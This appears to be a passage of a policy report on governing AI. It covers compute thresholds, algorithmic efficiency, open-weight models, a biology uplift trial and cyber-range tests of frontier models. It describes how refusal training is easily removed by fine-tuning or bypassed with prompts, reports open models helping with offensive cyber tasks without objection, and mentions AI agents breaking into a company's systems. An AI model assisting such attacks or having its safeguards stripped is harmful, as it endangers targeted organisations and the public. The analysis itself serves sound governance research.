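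The lowest estimate comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han. They trained small models with publicly available methods and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. The compute needed to match an earlier score on a set of fairly easy tests fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

| Basis of the estimate | g | Wait from 10^26 FLOP | Wait from 10^25 FLOP |
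|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with public methods and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 11.4 years | 6.3 years |
| Pool of four estimates, mainly of running costs | 2.5 | 5.6 years | 3.1 years |
| Statistical model of pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 4.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Statistical model of benchmark scores, December 2025 | 6 | 2.9 years | 1.6 years |
| Epoch AI's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
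| Catching up, median, 2023–2025 | 16 | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| Catching up, weighted mean, 2023–2025 | 60 | 1.3 years | 0.7 years |

A wait of nearly five years would give a legislature time to see a new capability appear, study it and pass a law before small actors could train models with it, but a wait of 1.3 years (g = 60) probably would not. The US Treasury's review of its cash threshold was already two and a half years late in July 2024, about twice that shorter wait. A government that doesn't know which estimate is right can't rely on the longer wait when deciding how soon to prepare defences. The same uncertainty gives it less reason to rush into monitoring small actors, who may not be able to train such models for many years.

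### Whether small runs benefit as much

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without various innovations. They compared modern transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, a design that transformers replaced after 2017.

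On small models, all the innovations they tested together saved only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for some that they didn't test brought the total to about 76-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference might come from innovations that save more as runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023. They estimated that the change from LSTMs to early transformers saved 352-fold at that size, a better balance between model size and amount of text saved 3.7-fold, and everything else saved 2.6-fold:

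352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The first two innovations account for most of this saving, and both help larger runs more. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large computing budgets. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses similar figures from the same research, calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the historical path of growing runs, but about every 13 months for runs held at 10^18 FLOP. At the slower rate, g ≈ 1.9 and the wait from 10^26 FLOP would be about eight years.

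However, the run a small actor can buy with $1 million is large by the standards of these experiments. At 6×10^23 FLOP, it is 600,000 times the size of a 10^18 FLOP run and about 46 times the size of the 2023 run in the extrapolation. Anyone who can afford it already gets the large savings from transformers. The finding that small runs gain less applies mainly to hobbyists and university groups, and to any future method that works well only above about 10^24 FLOP.

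The choice of baseline matters more for the wait. A company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP today already uses a transformer, so only improvements on today's methods, not the savings over LSTMs, will reduce the compute needed to reproduce that model. Gundlach and colleagues consider transformers built from specialised experts and trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers, which means no growth against that baseline. Measuring past progress against old methods could therefore make the future wait look too short.

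The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Forethought cites later research suggesting that the saving from specialised experts is more than twofold and grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test improvements in training data, which may help small developers more. Patel and Han found that better data had cut the computing needed 12-fold since 2019, and better model design only 3.7-fold. They suggest that careful selection of text matters most for small models, because large ones have the capacity to learn from poor text as well.

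Scale could also affect the wait because someone has to discover each improvement first. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past research, which found that the biggest algorithmic advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Small actors would then depend on large developers to find and publish new methods. A legal limit on the largest runs might slow those discoveries, and the compute needed for existing capabilities would then stay high for longer. Forethought similarly concludes that if much of the measured threefold yearly fall came from larger runs, the treaty's proposed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would remain effective for longer than its designers assumed, and there would be less need for their proposed restrictions on efficiency research.

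### How much catching up depends on the frontier

Scher's estimates avoid the problem with the LSTM baseline because they compare models released between 2023 and 2025. They also most closely match what a patient small actor wants to do. For one score level, which a model first reached in March 2023, the fitted line shows the computing needed falling 8.6-fold a year until July 2025. Over those 28 months it falls about 150-fold in total, nearly the 170-fold reduction that would bring a 10^26-FLOP capability within a small actor's budget.

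Other comparisons in the data are harder to believe. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, became the first model in Scher's data to reach another score level. A year later, EXAONE 4.0, with only 1.2 billion parameters, was among the models that had reached it. A critic who commented on the article couldn't explain that result, but pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and that test questions leak into training data over time. A small model may therefore match a large one's average score without matching its abilities in areas the benchmarks don't cover, which might include the ones regulators worry about.

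The critic also thought that removing Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 would bring the estimates close to the older ones. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still thought that the method overstates progress. Even so, the two expected similar results. The critic took a DeepSeek model from September 2025, trained with about 3.8×10^24 FLOP, and forecast that a year later some model would reach nearly the same score with about 3×10^23 FLOP. This 12.7-fold fall would bring the score within a small actor's budget.

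Part of the fall comes from distillation, which trains a model on the answers of another model, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI discusses, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the compute. But someone must first train the teacher with the full amount of compute, and the small actor needs access to the teacher's answers, which developers can restrict.

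Even without distillation, the first developer to reach a capability helps the others. Competitors learn that the capability is achievable, and the developer may publish how to achieve it, though published methods sometimes omit important details. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, compares three families of models that didn't use distillation. Gopher, from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute that two families from 2023 used to reach the same score on a reasoning test. Its paper described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference. This is only one test, but the later developers evidently had not reproduced whatever made Gopher efficient.

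Reasoning models complicate the comparison further because they work through many intermediate steps before answering, which can replace some training compute with inference compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. A small actor who uses less compute to train such a model then needs more for each answer. This may not matter for a few harmful answers, but it would for an operation that needs millions of them.

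The evidence suggests a shorter wait for small actors who benefit from what frontier developers release or fail to protect. A small actor who can copy a stronger model's answers and use good published methods might expect g to be between 6 and 20, which gives a wait of about two to three years from 10^26 FLOP. Without such help, a g of 3 or less seems more plausible, which gives a wait of about five years or longer.

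### Inflation tightens one threshold while efficiency loosens the other

Inflation made the $10,000 cash threshold catch sums worth about a seventh of the original amount, though lawmakers never lowered it. Efficiency has the opposite effect on a compute threshold. If g is 3, a developer who stays just under 10^26 FLOP can train a model in two years that would take 9×10^26 FLOP today. Efficiency also works much faster than inflation. The cash threshold took 51 years to become about 7.3 times stricter. At g = 3, a compute threshold becomes 7.3 times looser in

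ln(7.3) / ln(3) ≈ 1.8 years

To keep covering the same capabilities, regulators would have to divide the threshold by g each year. Starting from T₀, the threshold after t years would be

T = T₀ / g^t

This is the formula for the small actor's wait with the threshold in place of the required compute. A threshold that starts at 10^26 FLOP would fall as follows:

| After | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
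| 1 year | 3.3×10^25 | 1.7×10^25 | 6.3×10^24 |
| 2 years | 1.1×10^25 | 2.8×10^24 | 3.9×10^23 |
| 3 years | 3.7×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 | 2.4×10^22 |

At g = 3, California's threshold would come close to the EU's present one after two years, and only developers with millions of dollars would reach it. At g = 16, it would fall within two years below the amount of computing a small actor's budget can buy. A year later it would cover runs that cost $41,000, or about 4 percent of that budget. A threshold that follows a fixed capability therefore starts to cover small actors just when they can afford to train a model with that capability.

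Regulators who commit to a schedule in advance could make large mistakes. If they divided the threshold by 3 each year and the true rate was 16, after two years it would be about 28 times too high:

16² / 3² = 256 / 9 ≈ 28

If they made the opposite mistake, the threshold would be 28 times too low and would cover many developers whose models were much less capable than those it was meant to cover. Adjusting the threshold after measuring what recent models can do would avoid some of this error, but the adjustment would always come late.

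Leaving a threshold unchanged also has different effects in the two systems. When the Treasury kept its threshold the same, banks had to report more and more ordinary customers. If a legislature does this with a compute threshold, more capable models fall below it each year, and small actors remain exempt. The threshold would cover individuals only if regulators lowered it that far.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

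In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known case against these rules, the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds, as governments were using them, were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Recent small models often outperform much larger old ones, and many techniques improve a model without adding much to its training compute. Researchers also cannot reliably predict which capabilities will appear at a given scale. Hooker recommended thresholds that change with the models developers are releasing, combined with other measures of risk.

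The estimates of g support her criticism of fixed numbers. Even if g is 3, training a model with the capability that a threshold was meant to cover takes only a ninth of the compute after two years. But a threshold that follows the largest current models would rise as developers spent more, so it would stop covering a given capability even sooner than a fixed one. A rising threshold makes sense if the main danger comes from the newest and most capable models, but the threshold has to fall if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as useful help with a biological weapon.

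Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of the criticism. Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a first filter to identify models for closer examination, with later tests used to judge whether they are dangerous. Regulators can apply the filter before training begins, when there is no model to test, and revise it as methods improve. The EU's law also allows for errors in both directions. Companies whose models exceed the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

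This answers Hooker reasonably well for companies that regulators already know. Once a small company releases a surprisingly capable model, the Commission can examine it, but it can't designate a model it has never heard of. A small actor who trains one privately for $1 million has no duty to report it. Lowering the threshold to 6×10^23 FLOP would create that duty, but regulators would still need a way to find out who had rented the chips.

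## Running openly released models without training them

A small actor who downloads an open-weight model trains nothing, so no compute threshold applies to them, however low regulators set it. The developer has already paid for the training run, so the small actor needs only enough hardware to run the model or to fine-tune it, which means adapting it with brief further training on new text.

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute went into many open models. The last column of this table gives the cost of renting that much compute at the October 2026 index price of $2.74 per H100-hour, leaving out staff, data and failed attempts.

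| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute | Rent for that compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7×10^24 FLOP | $18 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8×10^24 FLOP | $11 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9×10^24 FLOP | $9 million |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 5.5×10^23 FLOP | $1 million |

Repeating the training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would cost about 18 times a small actor's whole budget, but anyone can download the model for nothing.

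### The hardware that one copy needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all its parameters in fast memory. If a model has N parameters and each takes b bits, the memory in bytes is

M = N × b / 8

Developers commonly work with 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, which makes the model a quarter of the size and usually a little worse. A model with a trillion parameters then needs

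10^12 × 4 / 8 = 5×10^11 bytes, or 500 GB

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so seven would hold the parameters. Servers usually contain eight, and the spare memory holds the text the model is processing.

| Parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware at 4 bits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB | Under $2,500 to buy in 2025 |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | One H100 | $2.74 an hour |
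| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight H100s | $21.92 an hour |

Fine-tuning takes more memory but little computing. Suppose someone adapts the 30-billion-parameter model with 10 million tokens of text, roughly the length of 75 novels. By the 6ND formula, that takes

6 × 3×10^10 × 10^7 = 1.8×10^18 FLOP

Full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 480 GB in total, which the eight-chip server has. It would take about ten minutes and cost less than $4. Full fine-tuning of the trillion-parameter model would need 25 such servers, but lighter methods need less memory because they leave the original parameters fixed and train only a small addition.

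Even the proposed treaty, the strictest rule suggested so far, would not cover any of this. It would monitor only training runs more than 5,000 times the size of the fine-tuning example, and it would allow 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, which is enough to run two copies of a trillion-parameter model.

### How many copies, and for how long

The model is free to obtain, but running it costs money by the hour. Renting the eight-chip server would cost about $192,000 a year, so $1 million would rent five for a year.

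The amount of work they can do depends on how many tokens they produce. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in use. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters at a time. If a trillion-parameter model uses 50 billion, the limit for one server is

8 × 4×10^14 / (2 × 5×10^10) = 32,000 tokens per second

Real servers are slower, mainly because the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. At a tenth of the limit, one server could run 64 conversations at 50 tokens per second each, and five could run 320 for a year. A company with 300,000 H100-equivalents, about the number at Anthropic's New Carlisle site, could run 2.4 million conversations at the same rate. Open weights therefore give a small actor a capable model but only a tiny share of the work that a large company can get from one. This shortfall matters for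 an operation that needs thousands of copies working for months, but hardly matters to someone who needs a few good answers.

Renting access by the token can be cheaper than renting a server. At the speed assumed above, 100 million tokens would take a rented server about nine hours and cost $190. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the price of a test run of that length at $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Those figures use the developers' advertised prices, and much of the text in such runs is probably input, which costs less than output. But a company that sells tokens can see its customers' requests and close their accounts, a power nobody has over a model running on its user's own card.

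### How far open models trail closed ones

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the most advanced models, and most of the results fall between three and seven months. Open weights would matter less if the lag were years.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the leading models. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, which is a generous test. When Epoch instead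 required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the older leader's, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch gives two reasons the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The same correction would increase Epoch's four-month gap to nearly eight months. However, the analysis warns that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve degraded versions.

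AISI's estimate covers only cyber capabilities. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology, where the lag could be longer or shorter.

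AISI also cautioned that these results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The newest figure suggests that open models had not clearly done so by the autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model in cyber capability in October, six to seven months behind closed models. Counted back from the day Epoch published the figure, that lag puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from no later than mid-March to mid-April.

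An open model can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, put it only 3.4 months behind the first closed model to reach that score. By then the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

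| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber tasks (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber index (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit one gaming card (Epoch AI) | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

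The last row applies to a person with no server. Epoch AI compared small open models with the best models of any size on four measures and found that models running on a single gaming card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months before. It trailed o1 slightly on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch notes that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. As of October 2026, Epoch's list of work on open models includes no newer estimate for gaming cards. Developers have continued to publish models of this size, including Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 in April 2026.

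These lags are much shorter than the two to three years or more that a small actor would have to wait to reproduce a 10^26-FLOP capability by training.

### Whether safeguards last

Closed developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also guard against misuse by customers with measures such as monitoring, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) and bans. These measures depend on the developer running the model, so they disappear when someone else runs a copy.

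An openly released model comes with its refusal training, but AISI describes such training as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds rather than what it has learned, which helps explain why a small amount of further training can undo it. AISI makes this general judgement in a report about capability, which did not measure how much fine-tuning each model's refusals withstand.

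AISI found that safeguards on some recent models did little to impede its tests, and that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused only occasionally and inconsistently. The Decoder, a news site, reports that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber tasks without objection when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it. American developers' models may do better at first. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) reports that independent tests have found the restrictions on Chinese open models far easier to bypass with prompts. But fine-tuning may still remove the safeguards from a model that resists clever prompts.

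Developers could instead leave dangerous material out of the training text, so that there is less dangerous knowledge for further training to restore. This is more promising for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen, than for hacking, which draws on programming skill that makes a model useful. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

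### Regulating the release

Open models have many users, who are hard to detect, but only a few publishers. Most of the strongest open models of 2026 come from a handful of Chinese companies, mainly DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. A government could require these companies to test a model before publishing it, delay publication or keep the weights private. Like the original duty on banks to report cash transactions, this rule would apply to a few large organisations, and the government wouldn't need to know who the users are.

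Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, doubted that overseeing a few large organisations would be enough. He described a "Big Compute" view of AI, in which capable models come from a few expensive and conspicuous clusters and giving a model away would be "financial suicide". He expected small, decentralised and open-weight models to undermine oversight based on that view. Two years later, companies do give away models close to the frontier. But these companies are still well known and announce their releases, so a government with jurisdiction over them could regulate them directly.

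Compute thresholds would be a poor way to decide which releases to regulate. All four models in the first table fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3 percent below it, which is well within the error of such an estimate. The European Commission could still designate one of them, but the compute figures would give it no reason to examine them.

China has proposed broader criteria. In October 2026 its ministries published draft export controls on advanced AI models, open for public comment until 15 November. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes thresholds including 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant leaderboards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about a tenth of that compute, so the ranking could matter more for current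 models. A ranking also adjusts as models improve and needs no correction for algorithmic efficiency. But, like a compute threshold that rises with the frontier, it would exempt a dangerous model once ten others ranked above it.

The draft would leave access through websites, apps and programming interfaces unrestricted, so foreign customers could keep using a Chinese model while its weights stayed in China. That is close to what a rule against misuse would require, but preventing misuse is not obviously the draft's main purpose. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its open models but is not doing so now. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and controllability in a July speech, and that the government has not settled how to balance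 them.

American rules have concentrated on closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Nobody could have switched off an openly released model. The White House also has a voluntary framework for reviewing some closed frontier models for cyber risk, but in August it reportedly did not cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, 2026).

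A mandatory US rule might be challenged as unconstitutional. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

### The case for open release

Defenders of open models object to treating their publication mainly as a danger. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* (2026) argues that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty, if government favours one way of building AI over another. Open models are flexible and often cheaper, so people can use them for problems that would be too expensive or impossible to solve with a closed model. They also make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. The institute adds that some of the criticism comes from leaders of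 closed-model companies, who compete with open developers.

AISI, which is more worried about misuse, lists many of the same benefits. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own work. Researchers can study the weights directly, which some safety research requires. Users can also depend on the model because no provider can alter or withdraw it. Anthropic's customers lost two models without warning in June, whereas users of an open model would have kept theirs. This permanence is also a danger, because the developer can't withdraw the model from criminals either.

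The two sides disagree most directly about cybersecurity. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week. Both can be right about different defenders. A technology company can start using a new model within days, but many of the organisations that criminals attack will still be running old software when the next open model appears.

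The Manhattan Institute proposes that the United States grant AI companies the antitrust exemption they want, so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the companies would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, since they must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and of little use to rivals who want to copy a company's best work. Most of the benefits the defenders cite don't depend on publishing the few models that would fail such an evaluation. The evaluation is the weak point, because it has to account for what users can do to a model after its release.

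### What a release rule cannot reach

A release rule can only affect future models. Users around the world already hold copies of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and their predecessors, and AISI describes the resulting risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible. Better ways of prompting, fine-tuning and combining these models with other software could also make them more dangerous after release, when regulators can no longer recall them.

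The publishers also answer to different governments. If the US government restricted American releases, developers in China could continue, and the Manhattan Institute argues that users would then depend even more on Chinese models. Chinese controls would not bind American or European companies. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states could agree to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists because they all have an interest in doing so, much as they cooperate over nuclear material. Their plan includes protecting weights from theft, because a thief who published a closed model would have the same effect as a developer who released it. But downloading a model, unlike taking uranium from a stockpile, leaves the original intact.

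One release is enough to defeat the rule. Suppose several developers can each build a model with some dangerous capability, and each has a 90 percent chance of keeping it private. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them do so is 0.9^n, where n is the number of developers:

| Developers able to publish | Chance that none does |
|---|---|
| 4 | 66 percent |
| 10 | 35 percent |
| 30 | 4 percent |

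The assumption of independence is too pessimistic for companies under one government, because that government can bind them all at once. It fits better when the developers are in many countries, or when some are too small for anyone to have noticed.

The number of capable developers is likely to grow. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not require a giant data centre. The chips that INF Tech rented in Indonesia, if they were B200s, could have done the computing in about 54 days. A developer would also need skilled staff and good data, which are probably scarcer than chips at this scale. Distillation, including the kind that companies carry out through many accounts, reduces the need for both. If the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V4-Pro's capability falls between threefold and tenfold a year, a small actor with $1 million will be able to afford it in roughly 15 to 32 months.

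A release rule would therefore work best in the first year or two after a dangerous capability appears, while only a few large companies can reproduce it. If both the American and Chinese governments applied the rule, it could give defenders more time than the four to seven months they have now for cyber capabilities. For models already public, a government could act only on the people who run them or on the companies that sell and rent them hardware. A trillion-parameter model still requires a server, which most small actors would have to rent from a company that keeps records, but a 30-billion-parameter model runs on a gaming graphics card.

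## What small actors can do with the models within their reach

Splitting cash works because the parts are worth as much as the whole. Whether the same is true of small actors with AI models depends on the harm they want to cause. If each attempt at it succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success, but repetition doesn't help if the chance is zero. So a modest model is dangerous for a given purpose if it can succeed at all and if failed attempts take little time and money. Each attempt takes days or weeks in a biology laboratory, while an attack on a computer network may take hours and cost a few dollars.

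### A laboratory trial with beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human help on five tasks that together simulate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who was in which group.

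The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five people without them (6.6 percent).

Too few people finished for this result to rule out a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

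They therefore ran a further analysis after seeing the results, which pooled all five tasks. It suggests that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A ratio of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside that interval. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 percent success rate by that estimate gives about 9 percent. The interval gives a range of 5 to 15 percent, so more than four out of five beginners would fail even at the top of it.

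The models helped most at the start. People who had them were further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69 percent compared with 55). They had much more trouble assembling DNA, because the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials. Heavier users did no better than light ones at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

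These results can't show what the models of late 2026 would do for a beginner. The strongest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and participants had them only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools, such as Biomni Lab, that make fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task the general models did badly. They warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case. Participants also had only four hours of training in using the models, and a determined group could practise for much longer.

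The work in the trial was also easier than a real attacker's would be, because the laboratory was already equipped and stocked, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and nobody had to combine them into one project. Strong scores on written biology tests had led people to expect much more help from the 2025 models than the trial found, so higher scores since then are weak evidence that models now help more with laboratory work.

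The trial may be a better guide to open models than to the newest closed ones. Its models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, as downloaded models do. If open models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general, which is uncertain, people could download a model comparable to those in the trial by spring 2026. CAISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

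### Specialised biological models

A general language model mostly helps people with what others have already written about. A specialised biological model trains on protein or DNA sequences and can predict the shape or function of a molecule that nobody has described. Chemists and doctors want this ability for designing medicines and vaccines, but someone could misuse it to look for harmful changes.

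Such a model can be small because it has to learn only one subject. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of biological sequence. By the 6ND formula this takes

6 × 10^9 × 10^11 = 6×10^20 FLOP

which costs about $1,100 at the October rental price and is about 1/170,000 of California's threshold. Even the revoked American order's biological threshold of 10^23 FLOP corresponds to only about $190,000 of computing, a fifth of a small actor's budget. The protein model AlphaFold 2 stayed below that figure. For general models, the thresholds assume that more compute brings more of every ability, including the dangerous ones. A specialised model can have one of these abilities without the rest, so its total compute gives little warning.

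AlphaFold 2 shows how capable a model can be with little compute, but it is not evidence that anyone can turn that capability into a weapon. A developer needs suitable data as well as compute, and laboratory measurements of dangerous organisms are much scarcer than ordinary text. The model's output is only a sequence, which someone then has to make and test. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 19 in 20 beginners failed to complete a routine version of that work, even with a known sequence and a stocked laboratory. So specialised models are more likely to help people who already have laboratory training. Beginners might benefit if a general model could operate the specialised one for them and check the results.

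### An attack on a simulated network

Attacks on computers require no hands-on skill, and researchers can test them safely on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

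The range is an easy target because the model starts with access to the network, the builders planted a route through it, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in AISI's cyber tests. If the same lag follows Mythos Preview's release, a comparable open model would come out between early August and early November 2026. This prediction could easily have been wrong, because the closed models that AISI matched to open ones all came out before the large jump in April.

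The most direct check is CAISI (2026), in which CAISI and AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same range. Moonshot had planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview.

| Model | Weights | Announced | Average steps, out of 32 | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | February 2026 | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
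| GLM-5.2 | Open | June 2026 | 11 | None |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Each model had only ten runs, so chance could easily explain the difference between one success and three. The average number of steps is a better guide, and on that measure Kimi K3 was closer to Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier, than to Mythos Preview. CAISI gave Kimi K3 a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It never turned one into full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

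Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company announced in mid-August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic then tested it on the same set of browser flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56, a difference well within chance. These rates are not comparable with CAISI's, which came from a different test set-up.

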